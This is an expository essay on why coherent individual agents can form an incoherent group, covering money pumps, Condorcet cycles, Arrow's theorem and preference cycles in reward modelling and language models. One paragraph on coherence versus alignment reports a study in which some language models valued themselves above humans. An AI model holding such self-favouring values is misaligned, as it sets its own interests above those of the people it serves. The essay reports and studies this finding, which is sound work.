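# Why a group of coherent agents need not be a coherent agent

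## What coherence means for one agent and for a group

An agent is anything that chooses between options, such as a person, a firm or a computer program. A group of agents may be a jury, a household, a stock market or a set of AI systems working on one task. Decision theory studies how one agent's preferences, beliefs and choices should fit together. Social choice theory studies how a group reaches a decision from its members' preferences or judgments. Even if every member's choices fit together, the group's choices in general need not. A committee whose members each rank the options consistently can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A by majority vote, and a market of consistent traders need not trade as one consistent trader would.

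### Preferences that fit together

For a single agent, the precise meaning of "fit together" starts from the preference relation, a record of how the agent compares options two at a time. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), A ⪯ B means that the agent considers B at least as good as A. The agent strictly prefers B when A ⪯ B holds and B ⪯ A does not, and it is indifferent when both hold. Most philosophers take a preference to be a judgment that explains the agent's choices, while many economists take it to be only the pattern of those choices. The difference rarely matters for one person, but a group makes choices without any obvious judgment of its own to explain them.

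An agent's preferences are transitive if it prefers A to C whenever it prefers A to B and B to C. Someone who prefers the train to the bus and the bus to the car should also prefer the train to the car.

Preferences are complete if, for every two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. A diner has complete preferences over a menu if they can rank each dish above, below or level with every other. Completeness is harder to believe when the choice is between teaching two more people to read and helping two more people live to sixty. For economists who equate preference with choice, completeness follows automatically, because a person who has to choose will choose something.

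A complete and transitive agent can rank any finite set of options and assign each a number, with higher numbers for better options. These numbers represent only the order, so the agent can't use their averages to compare gambles. Suppose one gamble gives even odds of getting the options numbered 2 and 4, and another gives even odds of getting the options numbered 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first gamble's is higher. Changing the best option's number from 5 to 10 preserves the order but raises the second gamble's average to 5, which is now the higher of the two.

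Decision theorists add the independence axiom to get numbers that can meaningfully be averaged. A lottery is any option whose possible outcomes have known chances. Under this axiom, mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, should not change which of the two the agent prefers. For example, someone who prefers tea to coffee should also prefer a coin flip between tea and water to a coin flip between coffee and water. Both gambles give water on one side of the coin, so only the other side should affect the preference.

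People break the independence axiom fairly often. In an example that goes back to the economist Maurice Allais in 1953, someone draws one of 100 tickets. One gamble pays $2,400 on every ticket. The other pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on the last one. Many people prefer the sure $2,400. If the 66 tickets instead pay nothing in both gambles, the choice is between 34 chances of $2,400 and 33 chances of $2,500, and many of the same people choose the $2,500. This breaks the axiom because the only change was to the 66 tickets, which pay the same whichever gamble a person takes. Many people who accept independence in the abstract still see nothing irrational in this pair of choices.

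### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed what follows from these conditions and a fourth, continuity. Continuity means that if B lies between A and C in the agent's ranking, the agent finds some lottery over A and C as good as B. This rules out outcomes so bad that even the smallest chance of them is not worth taking. Many people would refuse any gamble that set their life against $10, yet they would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, which carries a small risk of death.

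Take a finite set of outcomes and all the lotteries over them, including lotteries whose prizes are further lotteries. The agent's preferences over these lotteries satisfy completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence if and only if there is a function u, with one number for each outcome, such that the agent always ranks lotteries by their expected utility:

EU(L) = p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + … + pₙu(oₙ)

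Here p₁ is the probability of outcome o₁, and so on. Such an agent is an expected-utility maximizer. "Coherent" on its own means having preferences that meet the four conditions.

The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates the measurement with holidays. A traveler likes Cardiff best, Bangkok next and Amsterdam least. If Amsterdam is assigned 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok's number is found from the lottery between those two that the traveler finds exactly as good as Bangkok. If that lottery has a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, Bangkok gets 3/4. With 1 for Amsterdam and 5 for Cardiff, Bangkok would get 4, and each new number is four times the old one plus one. The zero point and the size of the unit can be chosen freely, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit, but everything else is fixed.

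That freedom matters a lot when there is more than one person. Two travelers with the same ranking and the same point of indifference get the same utilities, even if one longs for Cardiff and the other barely cares where they go. So the theorem doesn't justify adding one person's utilities to another's, which is the obvious way to try to build a utility function for a group.

The theorem also takes the probabilities as given. Leonard Savage removed that limitation in 1954 by starting from preferences over acts whose results depend on unknown facts. His axioms yield both a probability function and a utility function, so an agent's choices reveal what it believes as well as what it wants. Neither result requires the agent to calculate anything. Both also reveal little about the agent's goals, because even an "agent" that does nothing fits some utility function, as *Beyond Preferences in AI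 Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out.

### Paying to go in a circle

The usual argument for having transitive preferences is that an agent without them can fall victim to a money pump. This is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it with what it started with but less money.

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, describes a money pump set in a dean's office in 1955. There are three contracts: a full professorship at $5,000 (A), an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) and an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). The candidate prefers the more prestigious job when the salaries are close and the better-paid one when they are far apart. She therefore prefers A to B and B to C, but C to A. She starts with A and pays the dean $20 for each of three swaps, from A to C, from C to B and from B back to A. She now has A again and $60 less,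 and the dean can offer her the same swaps again.

A candidate who knows in advance that three offers are coming can do better. She can see that if she holds B, she will pay to get back to A, so accepting the second swap would leave her with A and $60 poorer. She would rather refuse it and keep C at a cost of $20. She therefore takes only the first swap and ends up with a contract she likes better than the one she had.

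Even with foresight, she can still lose money if the dean changes the order of his offers. Suppose he first offers to end the meeting and let her keep A if she pays $20. If she declines, he will offer to swap A for B at no charge, and if she declines that, to swap A for C at no charge. She reasons backward. At the last offer she would take C, so at the middle offer she would be choosing between B and C, and she would take B. The opening offer is therefore a choice between A less $20 and B, and she pays as long as $20 is not too much for her. Had she refused all three offers, she would have kept A without paying.

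This version still assumes that what she chooses at each point depends only on the options that remain open. Someone who could settle on a plan at the start and stick to it would avoid the loss, though Gustafsson argues that such resoluteness has its own problems. Few people ever meet such a dean, but the loss is only meant to expose a fault in the preferences, which is there whether or not anyone exploits it.

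### Why an unranked pair is not a tie

An agent with incomplete preferences leaves some pairs of options unranked, which is different from having preferences that go in circles. An unranked pair is not a tie. If two options were tied, a small improvement to one would make the agent prefer it, but an unranked pair can stay unranked after the same improvement.

In the standard example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* takes from the philosopher Joseph Raz, a person could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and neither career seems better to her. If the two were equally good, a slightly higher salary would make the legal career the better one. But it does not seem to. She prefers the better-paid legal career to the original one and still cannot rank it against music, so the original two were not equally good. This is the small improvement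 argument, and versions of it for preferences go back to the 1950s.

Some philosophers reply that one career is better and she lacks the knowledge to tell which, or that "better" is vague in such cases. Ruth Chang thinks instead that the careers stand in a fourth relation, which she calls being "on a par". These disputes are about value, and we can distinguish indifference from the lack of a preference ranking without settling them. If she is indifferent between two options, making either one slightly better or worse gives her a preference, whereas an unranked pair stays unranked after at least some such changes.

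An agent that is indifferent between two options will trade either one for the other if it also gets a penny. An agent that does not rank them may refuse both trades and keep whatever it has, as markets and committees with vetoes often do. Whether it is irrational to leave options unranked remains in dispute.

### From members to a group

Talking about a group's preferences requires a way to derive them from its members, and the formal way is an aggregation rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* introduces the idea with the simplest case, in which n people choose between two alternatives. Each person votes 1 for one alternative or −1 for the other, and the list of votes is called a profile. An aggregation rule is a function f that assigns every profile a group decision of 1, −1, or 0 for a tie. Majority rule adds up the votes and takes the sign of the total.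 Weighted majority rule multiplies each vote by a weight before adding. A dictatorship always returns the vote of one fixed person.

Two voters can produce four profiles, and a rule assigns one of three decisions to each, so there are 3⁴ = 81 possible rules. Three voters can produce eight profiles, which gives 3⁸ = 6,561 rules. The same definition applies when the members supply complete rankings, utilities or probabilities instead of votes, and the output is then a ranking, a utility function or a probability for the group.

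When a group follows a formal rule, "the group prefers A to B" means that the rule ranks A above B given what the members want. Another approach is to infer the group's preferences from its trades, without looking at how it decides, by offering it A when it holds B and seeing whether it accepts. This suits a market or a firm, where there may be no written rule, and it is close to how economists define preference in terms of choice. A group that refuses to trade B for A, and also refuses to trade A for B, could be indifferent between them or could have no ranking of the two. To find out which, one has to add a small bonus to one side.

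The two approaches can give different answers for the same group. Suppose a club's members vote to sell their old boat and buy a new one, but the treasurer has to sign the check and refuses. The club prefers the new boat according to the voting rule, but not according to its trades.

Either way, the result is a preference relation, so the conditions for one agent apply unchanged. The group is coherent if its preferences are complete, transitive and continuous and satisfy independence. If all the members have the same coherent preferences, the group can adopt them. A dictatorship over coherent members is also coherent, because the group's preferences are those of one member. The difficulty is in forming coherent group preferences when members disagree and more than one of them has a say.

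### Coherent is not the same as aligned

An agent is aligned when it acts as a named person or group intends, or as a written specification requires. Coherence is about how an agent's preferences relate to one another, and an agent can have either property without the other.

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) give an example of coherence without alignment. They asked 23 large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, to choose between pairs of options drawn from 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sampled triples of options formed a cycle, and a utility function described the choices well. But some of the models valued themselves above humans, despite their developers' efforts to control what they do.

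Researchers still disagree about how coherent such models are. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values*, used a harder test on models up to early 2026. They wrote 100 statements in seven versions each, from least to most attractive, and had the models choose between each version and each of 30 fixed alternatives. As the versions become more attractive, a coherent model should never choose them less often over the same alternative. On average, only 59.5% of the seven-version sequences passed, and the best model reached 80.1%. When the models compared two versions of the same statement directly, they picked the more attractive one about 97% of the time. By contrast, *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports that a single ranking for each of seven recent models predicted 94.4% of the choices not used to fit it.

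These results conflict less than they appear to, because the stricter test fails a whole sequence for a single dip of any size, and most sequences did rise overall. The models seem to have mostly consistent preferences, with frequent local reversals. That is enough to illustrate that an agent can pursue the wrong thing quite consistently.

"Coherence" also has another meaning in AI research. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) splits a model's error into bias, which repeats from one attempt to the next, and variance, which changes. It calls the share of error due to variance "error-incoherence." A model that gives the same wrong answer every time scores zero, and one whose answers scatter around the right one scores high. In the paper's tests of models from 2025, this share grew as the models reasoned for longer. Error-incoherence measures how erratic a model's mistakes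 are, so the result leaves open whether the model's preferences are transitive or complete.

An AI system can be aligned without being coherent. Suppose the person in the earlier example, undecided between becoming a lawyer and a clarinettist, has an AI adviser. A fully coherent adviser has to rank the two careers or be exactly indifferent between them, and if it is indifferent, the slightly higher legal salary will tip it toward law. It may then steer her toward a career she has not chosen. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a faithful system would not rank options that the person herself leaves unranked. Such an adviser violates completeness because it follows her preferences as they are. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that it remains unclear how to build such gaps into AI systems at scale.

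## Majority voting can produce circular group preferences

A group can choose between two options by majority vote, and with three or more options it can vote on every pair. The majority preferences can then form a circle, with A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A, even when every member's own ranking is consistent. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem in 1785, and social choice theorists call such a circle a Condorcet cycle.

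Three members and three options are enough. Ines ranks A above B above C, or ABC for short. Jonas has the ranking BCA, and Kim has CAB. They vote on each pair:

- A beats B, with the votes of Ines and Kim.
- B beats C, with the votes of Ines and Jonas.
- C beats A, with the votes of Jonas and Kim.

Each member could choose their favorite if deciding alone, but the group has no best option. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains that whichever option the group picks, two of the three members would prefer another. The group's preferences are complete but not transitive, so no utility function can describe them.

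### A money pump that passes every vote

Suppose the group owns A, and a trader offers to swap it for C if the group pays a $30 fee from its common fund. Jonas and Kim both rank C above A, so the motion passes if the fee is too small to change their minds. The trader then offers B for C at the same fee, and Ines and Jonas vote for it. Finally, the trader offers A for B for another $30, Ines and Kim vote for it, and the group owns A again but has paid $90.

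Each member voted for two of the three trades, yet all three members would rather have A and the $90. If one person made the same trades, the loss would show that their preferences were incoherent. Here each member's preferences are coherent, and the loss comes from combining them by majority vote.

Foresight helps the group about as much as it helped the job candidate in the dean's office, who also had circular preferences. If the members know that three offers are coming and that a refusal ends the dealing, they can see that accepting B will lead them back to A. The second offer is then a choice between keeping C and paying for two more swaps to end up with A. Jonas and Kim vote to keep C, so the group pays $30 only once, for a swap that a majority wanted.

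The dean's other sequence of offers works on the group too. The trader first offers to go away for $30 and leave the group with A. If the group declines, the trader will offer B in exchange for A at no charge, and if it declines again, C in exchange for A at no charge. Jonas and Kim would accept the last offer, so the middle offer would be a choice between B and C. Ines and Jonas would choose B, so the opening offer is a choice between B and A less $30, and Ines and Kim vote to pay. All three members foresaw how the later votes would go, and all three would have preferred to refuse every offer and keep A for nothing.

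A single person with circular preferences might escape the cycle by choosing a plan and sticking to it. This is harder for a group that chooses its plan by majority vote, because every plan loses to another one. One majority would rather take C than keep A, another would rather take B than C, and a third would rather keep A than take B.

### Whoever sets the order of votes picks the winner

Committees rarely vote on every pair. More often, a chair puts two options to a vote and then puts the winner up against the next one. With Ines, Jonas and Kim, the order decides the result:

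| First vote | Second vote | Final winner |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | C beats A | C |
| B beats C | A beats B | A |
| C beats A | B beats C | B |

The option that enters last always wins, so a chair who wants C only has to hold it back.

Members who see this coming can vote differently. Suppose the chair puts A against B first and holds back C. Everyone knows that C would beat A in the final vote but lose to B, so the first vote decides whether the group ends up with C or B. Ines votes against A, her favorite, because she prefers B to C, and B wins. But the chair can still get C by holding back A instead. A would beat B in the final vote but lose to C, so the first vote decides between A and C, and C wins.

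Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem extends Condorcet's problem to other ranking rules. Arrow argued for transitivity on the grounds that a group's choice should not depend on the path it took. Livson and Prokopenko note in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox* (2025) that majority voting on pairs meets all of the theorem's conditions except transitivity.

Charles Plott made the idea of path independence precise in 1973. A group divides the options into smaller sets, chooses from each, and then chooses among those picks. Path independence requires the final choice to be the same however the group divides the options. If Ines, Jonas and Kim start with the sets {A, B} and {B, C}, they pick A and B, and then choose A over B. If they start with {A, C} and {B, C}, they pick C and B, and then choose B over C.

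Legislators often have a chance to exploit this, because they usually vote on amendments before they vote on the bill. A bill's opponents can propose an amendment that has enough support to pass but causes the amended bill to fail. The political scientist William Riker argued that amendments to a 1953 agricultural spending act in the US House of Representatives formed a cycle, and other researchers have found cycles in the Swedish and Norwegian parliaments.

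### How often majorities go in circles

Three voters ranking three options can produce 6³ = 216 combinations of rankings, because each voter has six possible rankings. For majorities to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each of those comparisons needs at least two votes, or six in all. No voter's ranking can agree with all three comparisons, because they form a circle, so each voter must agree with exactly two and each comparison must get exactly two votes. That happens only if one voter has the ranking ABC, another has BCA and another has CAB. The three voters can hold those rankings in six ways, and the cycle in the opposite direction adds six more. Majority preferences are therefore circular in 12 of the 216 combinations, or 5.6%.

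If each voter is equally likely to have any ranking, 5.6% is also the probability of a cycle. Social choice theorists call this assumption impartial culture. Under it, the probability rises with the number of voters toward a limit of about 8.8%, which Georges-Théodule Guilbaud calculated in 1952.

One might have guessed 25%. Three majority votes can turn out in eight ways, and two of the eight are cycles. But Harrison-Trainor (2020), in *An Analysis of Random Elections with Large Numbers of Voters*, points out that the results are not independent, because an option that beats one rival is more likely to beat the other. In two-thirds of all rankings, A is either above both B and C or below both, which gives the two comparisons a correlation of 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. In a very large electorate, the probability that A wins both votes is then

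1/4 + arcsin(1/3)/2π ≈ 0.304

instead of the 1/4 that independence would give. B and C have the same chance, and at most one option can beat both of the others. An overall winner therefore exists with probability 3 × 0.304 ≈ 0.912, and the remaining 8.8% is the probability of a cycle.

More options make an overall winner less likely. Harrison-Trainor collects probabilities from several decades of calculations, and they imply the following chances that no option beats all the others:

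| Voters | 3 options | 5 options | 8 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.6% | 16.0% | 27.1% |
| 5 | 6.9% | 20.0% | 33.4% |
| 7 | 7.5% | 21.5% | 35.9% |
| Very many | 8.8% | 25.1% | 41.5% |

With four or more options, these figures understate how common cycles are, since an overall winner can sit above a cycle among the rest.

The probability of having an overall winner approaches zero as the number of options grows without limit. Sauermann's *On the probability of a Condorcet winner* (2022) gives the rate for a fixed odd number of voters. With three voters, the probability eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of options, so quadrupling the number of options halves it.

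Berchenko and Liu (2026), in *On the Cardinality of the Smith Set Under Impartial Culture*, proved the stronger result that, for any fixed odd number of voters from three upward, the probability that a single cycle runs through every option approaches 1 as the number of options, n, grows. With three voters, the probability that there is a top tier of exactly three options, each beating every option outside it, shrinks like 1/n^(3/2), much faster than the probability of a single winner. When a cycle includes every option, a chair who can keep proposing swaps can lead the group from any option to any other, and a majority will approve each swap.

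Impartial culture is a poor description of real voters, though. It assumes that the population splits exactly evenly on every pair, so chance decides each majority even in a huge electorate. If 51% of the population prefers A to B, a majority of any large enough electorate drawn from it will almost certainly prefer A too. Small systematic departures from impartial culture can therefore make cycles far less likely, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes.

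Departures from impartial culture can also make cycles more likely. *On the probability of a Condorcet winner* proves that some other distributions give a much lower chance of an overall winner, although some authors had suggested that impartial culture gives the lowest. For instance, if every voter is equally likely to have the ranking ABC, BCA or CAB, two-thirds of the population prefers A to B, two-thirds prefers B to C, and two-thirds prefers C to A. The majority preferences of a large electorate will then almost certainly form a cycle.

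Large real elections rarely produce circular group preferences, or cycles. Adam Graham-Squire and David McCune found one cycle in 189 ranked-choice elections in the United States from 2004 to 2022, a narrow one in a Minneapolis city council race. Nicolaus Tideman and Florenz Plassmann extracted 883 three-candidate contests from the ballots of real elections, with between 350 and 1,957 voters each, and 0.7% contained a cycle. Adrian Van Deemen's 2014 survey of 37 earlier studies found a much higher rate, 25 cycles in 265 elections, or 9.4%. That rate is probably too high, because researchers are more likely to write about an election with a cycle than one without.

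Small groups seem to be more prone to cycles. Andrew Myers, who runs an online voting service, looked at more than 10,000 nonpolitical polls. Among those with at least 10 votes, 17% had no option that beat every other. The share was 2.1% among polls with at least 100 votes and 1.2% among those with at least 300. Some of the small polls may have had ties rather than cycles, but the trend is the opposite of the one under impartial culture, where cycles become more common as the number of voters grows.

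### Why options on a line do not produce cycles

Voters often judge options along a shared dimension, such as left to right or cheap to expensive. A group's preferences are single-peaked if one can line up the options so that each member has a favorite and likes the others less the further they are from it in either direction. If preferences over income tax rates of 20%, 30% and 40% are single-peaked in that order, members may favor any of the three, but nobody ranks 30% last.

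The preferences of Ines, Jonas and Kim are not single-peaked along any ordering of A, B and C, because whichever option is in the middle, one of the three people ranks it last.

In 1948 Duncan Black proved that single-peaked preferences rule out majority cycles. If an odd number of members are arranged from left to right by their favorite options, the median member's favorite beats every other option. Against any option to its left, it gets the votes of the median member and everyone further right, who together form a majority. The same argument works for options to its right. When that option is removed, the members' preferences over the rest are still single-peaked, so another option beats all of those. Repeating this step ranks all the options from best to worst, so there can be no cycle.

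A group can avoid cycles with less agreement than this. Amartya Sen showed in 1966 that it is enough if, among any three options, there is one that no member ranks first, one that no member ranks second, or one that no member ranks last. The circular profile fails this condition because each option takes each place once. Discussion may also help, by getting people to see a question along the same dimension. Limited evidence from deliberative polls, which survey citizens before and after they are briefed on an issue and discuss it, is consistent with this.

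A group with single-peaked preferences can still be incoherent, because coherence also applies to preferences over lotteries. Suppose Ines favors a tax rate of 20%, Jonas 30% and Kim 40%, and Jonas prefers 20% to 40%. Ines and Kim both think 30% is only slightly better than the rate they like least, so they would rather toss a coin between 20% and 40% than accept 30%. But Jonas and Kim prefer 30% to 20%, and Ines and Jonas prefer 20% to the coin toss. Majority voting ranks the three tax rates consistently, but adding the coin toss creates a cycle that a trader who deals in gambles can still use as a money pump.

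Adding up the members' utilities would avoid cycles over both options and gambles, but it requires a way to compare one member's utility with another's.

### Human raters and the single score

Majority preferences also matter in training language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses to the same prompt. Developers use the comparisons to fit a reward model, which gives each response y a score r(y), and then train the language model to produce responses with high scores. The usual formula for turning scores into choices is the Bradley–Terry model:

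P(y beats y′) = exp(r(y)) / (exp(r(y)) + exp(r(y′)))

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, examined what happens when the raters' majority preferences are circular. They required only that a reward model score one response above another whenever most raters prefer it. A cycle makes this impossible, because the scores would have to satisfy r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A). If there are no cycles and no ties, the majority preferences rank the responses, and any scores that descend in that order will work. A reward model can therefore match the majority on every pair if and only if there is no cycle.

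They then proved that cycles are nearly unavoidable when a panel ranks many responses at random. With n responses and at least three raters, the probability of a cycle is at least 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n) for some positive constants c₁ and c₂. The probability rises fast because each separate group of three responses is another chance for a cycle. Under impartial culture, three raters have a 5.6% chance of a cycle on any three responses. Thirty responses can be split into ten separate groups of three, so the chance of at least one cycle is at least 1 − 0.944¹⁰, or about 44%. For 300 responses, it is more than 99%.

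Liu and colleagues also cover cases in which some responses are better than others. In what they call the Luce model, each response has a positive weight, and a rater builds a ranking from the top down, choosing each response with probability proportional to its weight. As long as the weights stay between fixed limits, the probability of a cycle still approaches 1 exponentially fast.

These are theorems about random rankings, and the researchers checked them with simulations but did not measure cycles in real ratings. The results also depend heavily on the panel being small. Under the Luce model, a rater puts one response above another with probability λ₁/(λ₁ + λ₂), where λ₁ and λ₂ are the responses' weights. This is the Bradley–Terry formula if each response's score is the logarithm of its weight, so a reward model could represent the whole population of possible raters perfectly. The cycles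 arise because a few raters are a noisy sample of that population. For a fixed set of responses with different weights, adding enough raters would eliminate the cycles. A cycle that persists as more raters are added requires real factions, like those of Ines, Jonas and Kim.

An alternative method, Nash learning from human feedback, does without scores. Developers train a model to predict, for each pair of responses, what share of people would prefer one to the other. Two copies of the language model then play a game in which each tries to produce the response that people would prefer. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can do better by changing its policy:

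max over π of min over π′ of P(π beats π′)

π and π′ are the two players' policies, which give the probability of each response. If one response beats every other, the equilibrium policy always gives that response, even if there is a cycle among the others. If no response beats every other and there are no ties, the equilibrium policy randomizes among at least three responses.

Suppose 55% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C and 65% prefer C to A. The equilibrium policy gives A one-third of the time, B half the time and C one-sixth of the time. Against a rival that always answers A, it wins with probability

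1/3 × 0.5 + 1/2 × 0.45 + 1/6 × 0.65 = 0.5

and the result is the same against B or C. No rival can expect to beat it.

The mixture is a sensible way to act on circular preferences, but it does not make them coherent. The group is indifferent between the mixture and A, and between the mixture and B, but it prefers A to B. An agent with transitive preferences would also be indifferent between A and B.

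The mixing, which Liu and colleagues present as a way to preserve minority preferences, does so only when there is no overall winner. If 51% of people prefer one response to all the others, the equilibrium policy always gives that response. Training with a reward model can instead go against the majority. In one of the paper's examples, two raters rank three responses ABC and three rank them CAB. C beats both alternatives by three votes to two, but A has the best average rank, so a fully optimized reward-based model would always answer A. Both results assume that developers put almost no weight on keeping the trained model close to the original, but in practice they usually give this some weight.

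### One language model, several rankings

A single language model can also behave like a committee. Suppose it draws one of the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB at random each time it answers. Every answer follows a consistent ranking, but over many trials the model picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of the time.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested whether something like this explains the circular choices found in language models. They asked seven open-weight models to compare pairs of items from four sets of 50, choosing the funnier joke, the person to sacrifice in a runaway-car dilemma, the larger US city, or the isotope with the longer half-life. They gave each model every pair many times, in four wordings and both orders, with random letters as labels.

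They first tested whether a single ranking plus random noise could produce the choices. If each item had one score and the noise were independent, a model that picks A over B 60% of the time and B over C 70% of the time should pick A over C at least 70% of the time. All seven models broke this rule by more than chance would explain, even when the wording and order stayed the same. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive and the executive rather than an old woman, but would sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. These choices form a cycle, but not every violation does. Picking A over C 65% of the time would also break the rule but still fit the ranking A, B, C.

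Chawla and colleagues then fitted a model with up to five rankings. On each comparison, it draws ranking k with probability πₖ. With probability αₖ it then tosses a fair coin, and otherwise it follows the Bradley–Terry formula with that ranking's scores, θ. The probability of choosing item i over item j under ranking k is

αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) × exp(θᵢₖ) / (exp(θᵢₖ) + exp(θⱼₖ))

They measured how many rankings each fit effectively used. The measure is 1 when a single ranking has all the weight and would be 3 if three rankings shared it equally.

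| Language model | Moral dilemmas | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.9 | 1.6* | 3.0 | 4.1 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.4 | 3.5* | 4.9 | 1.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.8* | 1.9 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 3.0* |

\* The fitting procedure did not converge well.

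In 19 of the 28 cases, the fit used clearly more than one ranking. To check that the extra rankings were not just fitting noise, the researchers held back a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted them from the rest. In most cases, a mixture of rankings predicted the held-back pairs at least as well as a single ranking did. The mixture improved predictions most for the moral dilemmas and half-lives, and little or not at all for the city populations and jokes.

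Human answers to the same moral dilemmas also split into several rankings. The largest, with 59% of the weight, places children and pregnant women above executives and criminals. Another, with 26%, gives priority to doctors and executives instead. Gemma 4's single ranking resembles the largest human one, with a correlation of 0.68.

The rankings do not always reflect values. DeepSeek-R1 places Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its rankings and 41st in the one with the most weight. It seems to make a few consistent mistakes about Denver.

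The mixture also leaves some of the inconsistency unexplained. OLMo 3 broke the consistency rule by more on half-lives than on jokes or city populations, yet the fit found only one ranking for half-lives and several for the other two. A single ranking cannot produce such violations. Noise that affects several items together could, and the researchers acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish such noise from a mixture of rankings. In tests on artificial data, the method recovered up to four rankings well but did worse with five, which casts doubt on the two values of 4.9. Nobody has confirmed the rankings by other means, such as examining the models' internals. The seven models are also small, with at most 35 billion parameters.

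These findings are compatible with the earlier ones in which a single ranking predicted most of a model's choices, because a ranking can be a good approximation and still miss a pattern in the errors. The findings don't settle whether anyone could pump money out of such a model, because each comparison was a separate prompt. A model that drew a new ranking for every trade could trade in a circle and pay each time, but one that kept the same ranking throughout a conversation would stop trading once it held its favorite.

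## Arrow's theorem extends the problem to other ranking rules

A committee whose majority preferences form a cycle could try another way of combining its members' rankings. Condorcet and his contemporaries studied such methods one at a time. Around 1950, Kenneth Arrow instead listed properties that a good method should have and asked which methods have all of them. He proved that none does when there are three or more options to rank.

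### What Arrow required

Arrow considered aggregation rules that take each member's ranking of the options, possibly with ties, and return one set of preferences for the group. There are at least three options, and the number of members is finite and at least two. In its now standard form, Arrow's theorem is that no rule meets all five of these conditions:

- The rule gives a result for every profile, meaning every combination of rankings that the members could have.
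- The group's preferences are complete and transitive.
- If every member strictly prefers A to B, so does the group. This is the Pareto condition.
- The group's ranking of A and B depends only on how each member ranks A and B. This is the irrelevant-alternatives condition.
- No member is a dictator, someone whose strict preferences the group always shares.

With only two options, majority voting meets all five. Three options have 13 possible rankings, counting those with ties, so three members can form 13³ = 2,197 profiles. A ranking rule must return a complete and transitive ranking for each profile.

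The irrelevant-alternatives condition limits how the group's ranking can change from one profile to another. Ines, Jonas and Kim have the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB. Suppose they all change their minds about B, and their rankings become BAC, CAB and BCA. Ines still prefers A to C, and the other two still prefer C to A, so the group has to rank A and C as it did before. Majority voting satisfies this condition because each vote compares only two options.

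"Dictator" is a slightly misleading name. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man called Zelig who has no preferences of his own and adopts those of whoever sits closest. On a committee of three that decides by majority vote, Zelig is always on the winning side, so he fits the definition without any influence. This can happen only because his habit limits which profiles arise. When every profile is possible, a dictator gets their way even if everyone else disagrees.

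### How the proof finds a dictator

The usual proof tracks which sets of members can determine the group's preferences. Call a set decisive for A over B if the group prefers A to B whenever everyone in the set does, whatever the other members want. By the Pareto condition, the whole membership is decisive for every pair. *Social Choice Theory, Arrow Possibility Theorem* (Starr and Moon, 2010) follows a proof by Amartya Sen that starts with the whole membership and reduces the decisive set to one person. The paper assumes rankings without ties, but the argument also works when ties are allowed.

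Sen's proof begins by showing that a coalition with power over one pair of options has power over every pair. Suppose the group prefers A to B whenever everyone in the coalition does and everyone outside it prefers B to A. Let each coalition member rank A first, B second and C third, and let each outsider rank B first, with A and C in either order. The group prefers A to B by assumption and B to C because everyone does, so by transitivity it prefers A to C.

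The outsiders could rank A and C in either order, and by the irrelevant-alternatives condition the group's ranking of that pair depends only on how individuals rank A and C. The coalition is therefore decisive for A over C. If the coalition's members instead rank the options CAB and the outsiders all put A last, the same reasoning makes the coalition decisive for C over B. Repeating these two steps makes it decisive for every pair in both directions.

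The proof then shrinks the decisive set, using the circular profile of Ines (ABC), Jonas (BCA) and Kim (CAB). Suppose Ines and Jonas are decisive together. Both prefer B to C, so the group does too. That leaves two possibilities for A and C:

- The group prefers A to C. Only Ines does, so she has got her way against both of the others, and her power spreads to every pair.
- The group finds C at least as good as A. Since it prefers B to C, it must prefer B to A. Only Jonas does, so his power spreads to every pair.

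Either way, one of them is a dictator.

The same argument works in a group of any finite size. We can split a decisive set into two parts and give one part Ines's ranking, the other Jonas's, and everyone outside the set Kim's. One of the two parts must then be decisive on its own, and we can keep splitting the decisive part until a single member remains. With infinitely many members, the splitting might never reach one person, so the theorem requires a finite number.

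The proof does not depend on counting votes. Any rule that meets the other conditions must rank A, B and C even when the members' preferences together form a cycle, and it can do so transitively only by letting one person's preferences override everyone else's.

### A cycle through every option

If a group's ranking rule meets all of Arrow's conditions except transitivity, some profile must give the group circular preferences. The cycle might involve only three options out of ten, with another option that beats them all. But Livson and Prokopenko proved that for any such rule, and however many options there are, some profile produces a cycle that runs through every option. Some of the steps may be ties, but at least one is a strict preference. No option then strictly beats all the others, because each has another that the group likes at least as much.

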